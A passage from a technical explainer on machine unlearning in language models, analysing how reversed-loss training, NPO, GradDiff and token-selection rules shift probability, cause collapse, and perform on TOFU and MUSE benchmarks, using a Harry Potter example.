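The calculations above treat logits as variables that a step changes directly, but real steps change weights that other predictions share. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that the simple rule is exact for the logits of a single context if training changes only the model's last layer and the input to that layer stays fixed. The step size η is then the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the input vector. The step counts of 5, 51 and 502 are therefore not predictions for a particular learning rate, though the ratios between them are informative.

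The count also depends on the optimiser. Zhai and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, which divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A small gradient therefore does not always mean a small step, and the probability of "Ron" might fall sooner than the formula predicts. But if the same batch also contains many unlikely tokens, their larger gradients still mostly determine the direction of the update.

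When all the weights can change, Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a step into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which gives the logit changes above. The second is the softmax, which turns changes in logits into changes in probability. The third measures how similarly the model processes two inputs, and it carries an update from one context to another. In their demonstration with handwritten digits, training a network on a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike. A reversed step on "Ron" in one sentence would likewise lower the probability of "Ron" in sentences the model processes similarly. This helps when those sentences are also about Harry Potter but does harm when they are about something else.

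*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives this spillover exactly for linear regression. Its measure, retain cross-leverage, is how strongly a change aimed at the forget set affects outputs on the retain set. The paper also tests several methods of making small image classifiers forget one handwritten digit, all matched to the same loss on the forget set. The resulting models still behaved very differently from one another on the forgotten digit, and they differed from a retrained model. So a developer who stops the reversed training at exactly the loss a retrained model would have cannot assume that the outputs will match.

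### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the shift towards tokens that were already likely the squeezing effect. They prove that a reversed step in a simple softmax classifier always lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most likely other token. The latter must gain probability because its logit rises by more than any other.

What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, a token v other than y gains probability only if

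p(v) > Σ p(u)² − p(y)

where the sum includes y. The right-hand side is the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes, divided by η, and a token gains share only if its own logit rises by more than that average. At the start of the Ron example the threshold is about −0.08, so every alternative gains. After seven steps it is about 0.20, and only Hermione is above it. As Ron's probability falls, the squeezing becomes more severe.

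Ren and Sutherland illustrate these cases with a classifier that has 50 possible labels:

- When the starting probabilities were nearly equal, at about 0.02 each, the probability taken from the penalised label spread evenly over the others.
- When a few labels had most of the probability and the step penalised the top one, the gain went mainly to three of the other likely labels and left the unlikely ones almost unchanged.
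- When the step penalised a label that already had a probability of about 0.00001, the top label rose sharply and all the others fell, including those that had been fairly likely.

The effect was stronger with 1,000 labels, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases with only a softmax and no language data, so the effect does not require a large network.

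Ren and Sutherland looked for evidence in language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They also tracked many other answers, including rephrasings and unrelated sentences, and nearly all became less likely during training. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's top choice at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the preferred answer's log-probability less, from −130 to −90.

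They also tested whether unlikely targets caused the squeezing. Before DPO, they trained one model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would penalize answers the model found likely. Other answers then lost probability more slowly, which means the squeezing was weaker. This supports the explanation better than the correlation alone, although DPO includes a term that raises the probability of the preferred answer, and plain reversal has no such term.

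The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes the squeezing effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent". That description fits the severe form of the effect, which a developer can reduce by not penalising tokens that are already unlikely. But every reversed step, however carefully applied, raises the probability of the most likely alternative.

### Where the probability goes during unlearning

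In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect during unlearning. Before training a model to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors, they had it generate a range of alternative answers to each forget question. They sorted these answers by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%, then tracked each group during training with plain reversal and with NPO.

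Under plain reversal, the target answers lost probability while the most likely alternatives at first gained it, as the one-step calculation predicts. Those alternatives later became less likely as the model broke down. NPO, which weakens the push on examples that the model has already unlearned, avoided the breakdown but still squeezed probability into the most likely alternatives, which stayed likely throughout.

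The likely alternatives were often the same answer in other words. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge how close each answer was in meaning to the one they wanted to remove, and the top group was the closest. After NPO, the unlearned model's answers scored only slightly below that group and above the middle one. They were considerably closer to the removed answers than a retrained model's. A model has not forgotten the topic if it rewords the original fact, as often happens here, or replaces it with a different fact from the same books, as in the Ron example.

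One of the paper's examples is weaker evidence than the averages. Asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the original model answered with a full sentence about writing in English to reach a global audience. After NPO it answered, "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L, the usual measure of overlap in wording, fell from 1.00 to 0.20, which would normally count as successful forgetting, although the answer still named the same language. But a model never trained on this author might well guess English too. The comparison with retrained models is more convincing because it allows for such guesses.

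The TOFU setting may also exaggerate the effect. After fine-tuning on one fixed wording, the original model gave its answer to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa a probability score of 0.98. Facts about Harry Potter appear in many wordings across the training data, so the probability may start out less concentrated on a single sentence. That would spread the gains over more alternatives, though many of them would still be about Harry Potter.

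### From one step to a whole run

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, accept Ren and Sutherland's analysis of a single step but object to using it to explain whole training runs. They argue that most fine-tuning combines terms that raise some probabilities with terms that lower others, and that the balance changes as the model changes, so a shift towards particular answers at one step may disappear later.

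One experiment tested whether the part of the loss that lowers probabilities steadily steers a model towards particular replacements. It used the answers the model gave at the end of training and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the next update would make those answers more or less likely. The same calculation also works for the probability-lowering part of the loss alone. If that part steadily steers the model towards those answers, its score should be positive at every checkpoint, meaning that it makes them more likely.

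In DPO, the probability-lowering part did not clearly steer the model towards its final answers on familiar kinds of prompts. On less familiar prompts, it did so only late in training. In two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, it generally pushed the model away from its final answers. So Ren and Sutherland's account of one step does not by itself explain what DPO does over a full training run.

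For unlearning, however, the results mostly support the simple account. Wang and colleagues also tested NPO without a retain term, removing 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from two small Llama models over 70 steps. The score was positive at every checkpoint, which suggests that lowering the probability of the forget answers steered the models towards the same replacements throughout. The test's design did not guarantee a positive score, because PPO's full loss scored close to zero even though it had produced the final answers.

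Their experiments did not include plain reversal or GradDiff. Like NPO, plain reversal has only a probability-lowering term, but it pushes much harder on forgotten examples, and Li and colleagues saw its early pattern followed by breakdown. GradDiff combines two terms, so Wang and colleagues' warning applies to it directly. Its retain term might change which replacements become most likely, particularly if the retain set contains sentences similar to those in the forget set. The one-step calculation is therefore a good guide to the start of a plain reversed run, but a less certain one after that.

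### A penalty without a target

The logit changes contain no information about what a good replacement would be. Suppose the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.01. The reversed loss at that position is log 0.01 whether the other 0.99 has gone to "Hermione", to an ordinary name such as "Sarah" or to a comma. Ordinary training on "Sarah" would have a target, and its updates would shrink toward zero as the model approached it. The plain reversed loss has no minimum, so training on it never settles on any replacement.

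Yao and colleagues saw the lack of a target as an advantage when the developer has only bad answers to train on. They argued that moving away from those answers is almost guaranteed to work and may be the most efficient option. Their example is a question about how to hurt people, which a model might start to answer with "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire". But the Ron calculation applies here too. If "Gun" is the most likely answer and "Poison" comes second, penalising "Gun" raises the probability of "Poison" most. Penalising all three could still leave one of them as the most likely answer, at least at first.

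The argument for reversing the loss is stronger when any harmless output will do, including nonsense. A developer who only needs to remove a dangerous answer may accept a model that replies to that question with gibberish. The Harry Potter task also requires ordinary English, so the model still needs a sensible way to complete "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Eldan and Russinovich's method tries to supply one by estimating what a model that had never read the books would say.

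## Most words in a novel are ordinary language

Only someone who knows the books would follow "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron", but most words in the forget set don't require that knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich give another example, in which Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is ___". If the novel fills the blank with "Harry", the reversed loss penalises the model for predicting it. But a reader could predict it without the novels, because the sentence has just named the speaker and people usually give their own name after "my name is". Eldan and Russinovich worry that the model would unlearn the meaning of "my name is" instead of the books.

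One step would do very little of this. It would make "Harry" slightly less likely, partly by lowering that name's logit and partly by weakening whatever in the weights lets the model repeat a speaker's name in an introduction. But the novels have many characters whose names recur constantly. Each recurrence penalises this same skill, whichever name it involves, so over millions of tokens the skill could weaken more than the model's tendency to predict any one name.

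### One sentence, token by token

Here is an invented sentence in the style of the series: *The boy with the lightning scar was Harry Potter, and when Hagrid asked his name he said "Harry".* The table treats each word and punctuation mark as one token. A topic token is one that only someone who knows the series could predict. A fan has no real advantage over anyone else in predicting ordinary language, even if neither could be sure of the exact word.

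| Tokens, in order | Class | What helps to predict them |
|---|---|---|
| The boy with the | Ordinary language | English |
| lightning scar | Topic | Knowing about Harry's scar |
| was | Ordinary language | English |
| Harry Potter | Topic | Knowing whose scar it is |
| , and when | Ordinary language | English |
| Hagrid | Topic | Knowing the characters |
| asked his name he said " | Ordinary language | English |
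| Harry | Recoverable from context | The name earlier in the sentence |
| " . | Ordinary language | Punctuation rules |

Only five of the 22 tokens in this sentence are topic tokens, even though it has more names than most. "Harry" is a topic token after "was" but not after "said", where it can be recovered from context, so a list of forbidden names could not identify the topic tokens.

Eldan and Russinovich ran into this problem with their method of training on generic replacements. On a sentence like "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the method would have taught the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. They found that this did make the model's text inconsistent. Part of their fix was to leave a name out of the loss from its second appearance in a passage onwards. This rule is crude because a repeated name can still depend on knowledge of the series, as the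 second "Ron" does when a passage mentions Ron and later says that Harry's best friend is Ron.

The classes also depend on what is meant to be removed from the model. If the target is the wording of the novels, even "the" can matter, because a model that has memorised a chapter may assign the word a much higher probability where it appears there than a model that has not.

### How the penalty falls on ordinary words

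A reversed step lowers the logit of the actual token by η(1 − p), so the reduction is largest for tokens the model gave a low probability. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the five topic tokens and to the second "Harry", and 0.5 to each of the 16 ordinary tokens. With η = 1, the reductions add up to 0.5 on the topic tokens, 0.1 on the second "Harry" and 8 on the ordinary tokens, which is about 93% of the total.

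The balance is less lopsided when the model has learned the topic less well. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that the model tended to give hand-labelled key tokens a low likelihood. The balance is probably more lopsided for a famous series, which the model is likely to have learned well.

Many of the pushes on ordinary words cancel at first. Suppose that in some context the novels continue with "said" six times in ten and "asked" four times, and the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Ten reversed steps computed from these probabilities lower the logit of "said" by 6 × 0.4 and raise it by 4 × 0.6, so it doesn't change. But this balance is unstable. If the probability of "said" falls to 0.59, the same ten steps lower its logit by 2.46 and raise it by only 2.36, so the probability falls further. Ordinary training would move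 it back toward 0.6.

### Models that stop using the prompt

If reversal damages the skill behind "my name is", an unlearned model should have trouble using information that its prompt states outright. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested this on two small chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They removed 5% of TOFU's invented authors, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. Someone who pastes in a page of a novel may reasonably want a summary of it, even from a model that has forgotten the book.

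On Gemma, plain reversal and GradDiff both reduced the score on these questions to nearly zero. One prompt explained how a Kuwaiti author drew on his childhood in Kuwait City, and the model after plain reversal answered with the letter "n" over and over. That model had stopped writing English altogether, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its ability to read context in particular.

After NPO, a gentler method related to reversal, Gemma still wrote fluently, but a language model acting as judge scored its responses 0.81 out of 1 when the prompt contained the answer. In one example, the prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and the model replied that she grew up in Tokyo. Adding a term that kept the model's predictions close to the original model's on such prompts raised the score to 0.98. It also slightly raised the score on the same questions without the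 answer in the prompt, from 0.19 to 0.25, although that score should be low.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model relies on each prompt token by removing it and recording the change in the log-probability of the model's answer. In models that had collapsed, none of the prompt tokens mattered, and the output was nonsense whatever the question. The paper attributes the collapse to penalising all tokens equally. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" concern the event to be forgotten, but the loss also penalises "when", "did" and "get". This explanation is plausible, but the measurement only shows which tokens a collapsed model ignores, not which penalties caused the collapse. A better test would be to penalise only the topic tokens and see whether the damage goes away.

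### Rules for choosing tokens

Choosing tokens means giving each position t in the forget set a weight w(t) in the reversed loss:

L(weighted) = Σ w(t) log p(x(t))

Plain reversal gives every token a weight of one. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", where ideally only "Carrie" would have any weight. Labelling three million tokens by hand is impractical, so researchers have proposed several rules for setting the weights automatically.

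*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Unlearning, which chooses the tokens to penalise by comparing the predictions of two assistant models. In the basic version, one assistant learns from all the data and the other from the retain set alone. The method selects a token if the probabilities the two assistants give it differ by more than a threshold, usually 0.8 or 0.9. The assistants can be language models or simple n-gram models, which predict a word from the two or four words before it. The method also penalises a window of five tokens around each selected one, to make sure the whole phrase is removed. In "My name is Harry", selecting "Harry" would therefore also penalise the ordinary words "name" and "is".

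*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) gets the labels from an outside model. One version prompts ChatGPT to separate unwanted words from general ones. The other hides each word in turn and uses DistilBERT, a small model, to predict it from the text on both sides. If DistilBERT predicts the word correctly, the method treats it as general.

Other rules need no second model. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

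H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

One method sets each token's weight in proportion to its entropy and rescales the weights to average one. This is meant to give more weight to names and professions, where the model has many options, than to a word like "the" in a fixed phrase, where it is nearly certain. In a TOFU answer about a woman whose parents were a waiter and an optometrist, the method puts the most weight on "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of the two job titles.

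Entropy seems a poor way to weight tokens in a series that the model has memorized. If the model assigns "Ron" a probability of 0.999 and "Hermione" 0.001, the entropy is about 0.008. If ten adjectives are equally likely, the entropy is 2.3, so an ordinary adjective would get about 290 times the weight of "Ron". Koh and colleagues flatten the probabilities before computing the entropy, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

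Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, acknowledge that deeply memorised facts can have low entropy, and they give entropy only 30% of the weight in their score. The other 70% comes from attribution, which they measure by masking all the nouns in the question and seeing how much the log-probability of each answer token changes, in either direction. They then penalise the top 20% of tokens in each answer.

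Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define a topic token by its conflict with the retain set. Let R(θ) be the retain loss for weights θ, and ℓ(θ) the forget loss on one token. The token's conflict is

κ = min over θ of [R(θ) − R(min) + ℓ(θ) − ℓ(min)]

where R(min) and ℓ(min) are the lowest values the two losses can reach. If some setting of the weights forgets the token completely and still does as well as possible on the retain set, κ is zero. A model that had to forget "the" could not do this, so "the" has a high conflict.

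Computing κ directly would take a separate training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a small scorer that reads the model's internal state at each token and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Every token starts at one half, and training alternates between updating the model and updating the scorer. A target for the share of selected tokens stops the scorer from avoiding conflict by selecting nothing. They prove that if topic tokens and ordinary tokens separate cleanly by conflict, the best joint solution selects only topic tokens. The proof requires a forget loss with a minimum, which plain reversal lacks, so their method uses a version that fades as a token becomes unlikely. They acknowledge that the separation may be only approximate in natural language.

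The two uses of "Harry" in the invented sentence are a useful check on these rules, which should penalise the name after "was" and spare it after "said". The last two columns below are inferred from each rule for a model that knows the series well and were not measured.

| Rule | "Harry" after "was" | "Harry" after "said" |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models disagree (Wan and colleagues) | Penalised | Spared, since both can copy the name |
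| DistilBERT cannot fill the gap (Zhou and colleagues) | Probably spared, since "Potter" comes next | Spared |
| High entropy (Koh and colleagues) | Mostly spared, since the model is sure | Mostly spared |
| Depends on earlier nouns (Wu and Zhou) | Penalised | Penalised, since masking hides the earlier name |
| Low conflict with the retain set (Yüce and colleagues) | Penalised | Spared if people introduce themselves in the retain set |

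Comparing two language models seems to work best here, but the advantage disappears with n-gram assistants. Their context is too short to include the earlier name, so they cannot identify the name as copied.

### How much selection restores

Wan and colleagues tested Selective Unlearning on TOFU, where they removed 10% of the authors, and on MUSE-News, the part of the MUSE benchmark that uses BBC articles instead of the Harry Potter novels. Their method includes a retain term, so GradDiff is the fair comparison. In the table, "drift penalty" means a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on the retain set. All scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better in the columns for copying, forget questions and forget answers.

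| Method | News: retain questions | News: forget questions | News: copying | TOFU: retained authors | TOFU: real authors | TOFU: world facts | TOFU: forget answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Plain reversal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Reversal with drift penalty | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
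| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Selective, n-gram assistants | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Selective, language-model assistants | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

On the news articles, retained knowledge fell from 0.55 to 0.00 after plain reversal. Adding the retain term brought it back to 0.17, and token selection added only two or three points. Models trained with methods that kept more, such as NPO with a retain term, could also still answer many of the forget questions. MMLU accuracy was 0% after plain reversal, 21% after GradDiff, and 19% or 26% after token selection, depending on which assistants were used. Guessing would give about 25%.

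The TOFU gains are uneven. Selection improved the score on retained authors from 0.39 to 0.44 or 0.48, but GradDiff scored higher on world facts and real authors. These columns use the truth ratio, which compares the likelihoods of correct and wrong answers. GradDiff's 0.73 and 0.75 are well above the original model's 0.55, so GradDiff did not leave the model unchanged. Selection with language-model assistants stayed closer to the original model on all three retain measures, which is preferable if the aim is to preserve other knowledge as it was.

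The 2026 methods look better, though mostly for a different reason. Koh and colleagues compared entropy weights with equal weights and used a retain term with both, so their equal-weight baseline is a form of GradDiff. Their forget score is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, and a score above 0.05 counts as a match. These are their results for removing 10% of TOFU's authors.

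| Model | Forget score: GradDiff | Forget score: entropy | Usefulness lost: GradDiff | Usefulness lost: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.002 | 0.32 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00002 | 0.47 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0000007 | 0.01 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Entropy weights mainly improve forgetting and barely change usefulness. On the 1B model, the average probability of the key answer tokens was 0.957 before unlearning, 0.578 after GradDiff and 0.415 with entropy weights, the same as in a retrained model. On the 7B model, the method did not match retraining and reduced usefulness slightly more than GradDiff did.

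Wu and Zhou report larger gains in retention. They scored how much of the retain set Llama 2 7B could reproduce. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 after reversal on all tokens, but only to 0.63 after reversal on the top fifth. On the forget set, it fell from 0.81 to 0.16 with all tokens and to 0.07 with the top fifth. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that penalising fewer tokens also changes the overall strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty might therefore explain part of the gain in retention. But in another test, with a confidence-weighted loss, raising the share of selected tokens from 20% to 60% made both retention and forgetting worse. If only strength mattered, penalising more tokens should have improved forgetting.

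The gains from selecting tokens nearly disappear on longer passages, which are more like a novel than TOFU's short answers are. When Wu and Zhou removed hazardous knowledge from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy on biology questions fell to 42.2% using all tokens and 42.1% using only selected ones. MMLU accuracy was 51.6% and 52.3%, compared with 57.9% before unlearning. Selection helped somewhat more on the larger Qwen3-8B, where it raised MMLU accuracy after unlearning from 56.2% to 58.6%.

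Yüce and colleagues measured forgetting by the drop in a judge's score across rewordings of each question, subtracted the percentage loss on retained questions, and called the result unlearning quality. On TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, GradDiff scored 22.4 (39.7% forgotten, 17.3% of retained knowledge lost) and their method scored 91.7 (95.2% forgotten, 3.5% lost). They also removed ten real public figures from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. This is closer to the Harry Potter task, because the model learned about these people in its original training. There the two methods produced almost equal forgetting, but the model lost 36.7% of the retained knowledge with GradDiff and still lost 22.7% with the new method, which combines selection with a better loss.

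None of the rules finds topic tokens very reliably. Yüce and colleagues compared them using AUROC, the chance that a rule ranks a random topic token above a random ordinary one. Learned weights scored 0.75 and entropy about 0.67. Comparisons of two assistant models scored between 0.54 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Koh and colleagues, using different labels, found that entropy scored at least 0.06 higher than the next-best rule they tested, which scored 0.66.

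### What better selection cannot fix

Even perfect token labels would not make the reversed loss work well. Yüce and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with the correct label for every token in the TOFU forget set, comparing two forget losses, each combined with a retain term. With the plain reversed loss, the model forgot 47.4% with 7.9% unintended damage, for a net score of 39.5. With a loss that fades as a token becomes unlikely, it forgot 90.2% with 3.9% unintended damage, for a net score of 86.2. Without token labels, a fading loss scored 41.5, slightly better than the plain reversed loss with perfect labels.

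One reason is that the loss still doesn't specify where the probability taken from a topic token should go. Selection can spare "novel is" and penalise only "Carrie", but another token has to fill that position, and the squeezing effect favours whatever the model already found likely. The result may not be ordinary English. After Selective Unlearning with n-gram assistants, Wan and colleagues asked for the size of a Scottish bottle deposit, and the answer began "10 said said said". Questions about a forgotten TOFU author got a string of capital S's. Questions about retained authors still got normal sentences after the same method, so the damage was localised, but a model that had never read the forgotten text would not write the garbled answers.

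A model writing an answer continues from its own words, so even a sensible penalty on one token can disturb the text after it. Koh and colleagues point out that a small change early in an answer can alter everything that follows, including words the training never penalised.

Topic tokens also share weights with ordinary ones, so a penalty on "Harry" after "The boy with the lightning scar was" can make it less likely after "My name is" or "Prince". Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of spillover when they applied NPO to TOFU and penalized only the words that ChatGPT had labelled unwanted. The loss on the general words still rose, and the model's usefulness score fell by 74%, compared with about 86% (from 0.76 to 0.11) when the penalty covered every word. Training the model normally on the general words in the same passages, instead of only leaving them out of the penalty, kept their loss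 low and slowed the decline in usefulness.

Their results on the Harry Potter novels suggest that token selection matters less than the other parts of a method. They used DistilBERT for the labels because each sample of around 175,000 words was too long for ChatGPT. The original model scored 69.4 out of 100 on the fan-wiki questions. Their full method, which also replaces the reversed loss, scored 40.2 with a retain term and 0.0 without one. GradDiff scored 3.7. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 52.7 with a retain term and no token selection.

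In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) object to penalising tokens because a penalty on the output ignores how the context led the model to it. Their method trains small additions to the model's attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw on earlier ones, to weaken the links that retrieve the unwanted fact. In the invented sentence, this could in principle stop "lightning scar" from leading to "Harry" while still letting the first "Harry" lead to the second. They report strong results on TOFU and on hazardous knowledge, but a novel would be a harder test because it has far more of these links, many involving the same names.

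## Running the reversed loss for many steps

A developer who runs plain reversal and tests the model every few steps will usually see very little change at first, then a short period in which the model has lost some of the topic but still answers other questions well, and then gibberish. On the Harry Potter novels in MUSE-Books, a single pass over the text was apparently enough to produce gibberish, so a developer who tested only between passes would have missed any useful period.

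### From no change to gibberish

TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors, is a good place to watch this happen, because researchers can compare each stage of a run with a retrained model. Maini and colleagues use two scores. The first, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each forget question:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

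Each probability is adjusted for answer length. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio. Forget quality is the p-value from a test comparing these ratios with those of a retrained model, so a high value counts as a match.

The other score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single very low value can make the harmonic mean very low. If eight of the measurements are 0.6 and the ninth is 0.001, utility is about 0.009. A utility of zero therefore means that the model failed badly on at least one measurement, but not necessarily on all nine.

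The usual name for the breakdown, catastrophic collapse, comes from *Negative Preference Optimization*. In its test of plain reversal, with ten passes over 5% of the authors in the dataset, utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell too, even though the model hadn't relearned anything. It fell because forget quality measures similarity to a retrained model, which has no particular reason to avoid the right answers. A model that assigns the right answers far lower probability than wrong ones is as easy to tell apart from a retrained model as one that can still produce them.

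### A loss with no floor

The reversed loss on a token is log p, which has no lower limit. Lowering a memorised token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 reduces the loss by about 4.6. Lowering it from one in a million to one in a trillion would reduce the loss by 13.8 without noticeably changing the model's answers.

The push on the token's logit doesn't fade either, as the one-step calculation showed. *Negative Preference Optimization* analyses this for a linear classifier, which scores a class by multiplying the input x by a set of weights. Once the classifier has stopped predicting the penalised class, each step still lowers that class's score by about η|x|², so the score falls linearly with the number of steps. If that decrease is 0.5, another hundred steps lower the score by 50 and divide an already tiny probability by more than 10²¹.

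The same weights also score other inputs. Suppose another input overlaps with x enough that its score falls a tenth as much, by 0.05 per step. After ten steps the drop is 0.5, which may do little harm. After a hundred it is 5, which cuts the odds of that class by a factor of about 150 on an input the developer never meant to change. This would explain why the useful period is so short. The forgotten example needs a drop of only a few points, and the run can reach that before the smaller drift elsewhere adds up. Further steps add damage without useful forgetting. The NPO paper accepts that some divergence may be unavoidable when undoing training, and objects mainly to its speed.

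*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, a study from July 2026, reports a demonstration on Llama 3.2 1B in which plain reversal drove the loss on the retain set into the hundreds within about ten steps. A model that guessed evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12 per token. If the reported figure is also an average per token, the model had become far worse than random guessing, which is possible only if it gave high probability to wrong tokens. The speed may not be typical, because the run used one example per step and started from a model already altered by a different unlearning method. The study also reports a utility of 0.000 for plain reversal in a separate test.

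A retain term can keep the model from drifting, but only while its gradient is strong enough to balance the gradient of the reversed loss, which never weakens. Suppose GradDiff gives equal weight to one forget token and one retain token. An update that cuts the forget token's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the combined loss even if it also makes the retain token ten thousand times less likely.

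The 2026 study tested GradDiff and thirteen other methods at three model sizes, measuring how far the correct token led or trailed its strongest competitor at the most uncertain point in each answer. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, this margin stayed above a retrained model's, so the models had forgotten less than retraining would have achieved. The exception was GradDiff on the 8B model, which had collapsed, with ROUGE scores of 0.09 or lower on real authors and world facts. On the 1B model, GradDiff still had a utility of 0.470.

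### A perfect score for one repeated word

Li and colleagues used plain reversal to remove 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU from Llama 3.2 1B. When asked what Takashi Nakamura's parents did for a living, the original model answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. The unlearned model's answer collapsed into the word "always" repeated over and over.

The model's scores for the probability of the original answer, the overlap in wording and the truth ratio were all 0.00, which means perfect forgetting on these measures. Li and colleagues report the truth ratio as 1 − R and set negative values to zero, so a model that gives right and wrong answers equal probability scores the same as one that makes the right answer a million times less likely than the wrong ones. TOFU's forget quality can detect this difference because it compares the whole set of ratios with a retrained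 model's, but computing it requires that retrained model. Li and colleagues instead had a language model grade the answers for naturalness and similarity to the original, and an answer that repeats one word should fail on naturalness.

The word "always" has no obvious connection with the question. One possible explanation is that a run repeatedly penalises the words in the forget set, so a word that rarely appears there can gain probability in one context after another until it is the most likely next word in all of them. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

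### How forgetting spreads through shared weights

The linear classifier has only one set of weights for each class. In a language model, the effect on other text depends on how billions of weights contribute to both. A dot product of two gradients gives a good estimate for a small step. Let ∇ℓ(forget) be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set and ∇ℓ(other) the gradient on some other text. A reversed step moves the weights by η∇ℓ(forget), so the loss on the other text changes by approximately

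η ∇ℓ(other) · ∇ℓ(forget)

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a gradient on other text of (1, 2). With η = 0.01, the reversed step raises the forget loss by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10 and the loss on other text by 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05. The loss on other text rises whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive, which is exactly when ordinary training on the forget set would have lowered it. Training on the Harry Potter novels presumably made the model slightly better at predicting other English fiction, and a reversed step undoes some of that improvement.

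Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect over a whole run in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. Their G-effect is the dot product of the gradient of the loss on some data and the gradient of the unlearning objective, so a negative value means that unlearning harms performance on that data. They used plain reversal to remove 5% of TOFU's authors from Llama 2 7B in about 60 steps. The G-effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000, and on other data it fell in the same way and by a similar amount.

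Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. Each value measures the effect of a single step, so the later return towards zero didn't mean that the model was recovering from the accumulated harm. The effect was largest in the first third of the network's layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. It was smaller in the middle and later layers, but stayed large in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer was simply scaling its outputs to push the unbounded loss lower.

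They blame the excess on a factor of 1/p in the gradient, since ∇log p = (1/p)∇p. At a probability of 0.001, this factor is 1,000. But the gradient of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so multiplying by 1/p gives 1 − p, which never exceeds one. The factor therefore keeps the push on the logit from fading as p falls, but doesn't make it explode. The huge values in the middle of the run probably also reflect a growing gradient on the other data, since a model that has begun to fail there has a steeper loss.

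Short runs give better results. Wang and colleagues found that when they limited the extent of unlearning, even plain reversal could do more to remove the topic than to damage the rest of the model.

### Comparison with 100 retrained models

To find out how often a run ends up in the useful period, researchers need to know reliably what retraining would have produced. Getting this information is practical for small image classifiers. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten categories. It compares 100 models trained without the forget set with 100 unlearned models. For each image, it records how strongly each model's output favoured the correct category, then measures the difference between the two sets of 100 results. A difference of zero would mean perfect unlearning.

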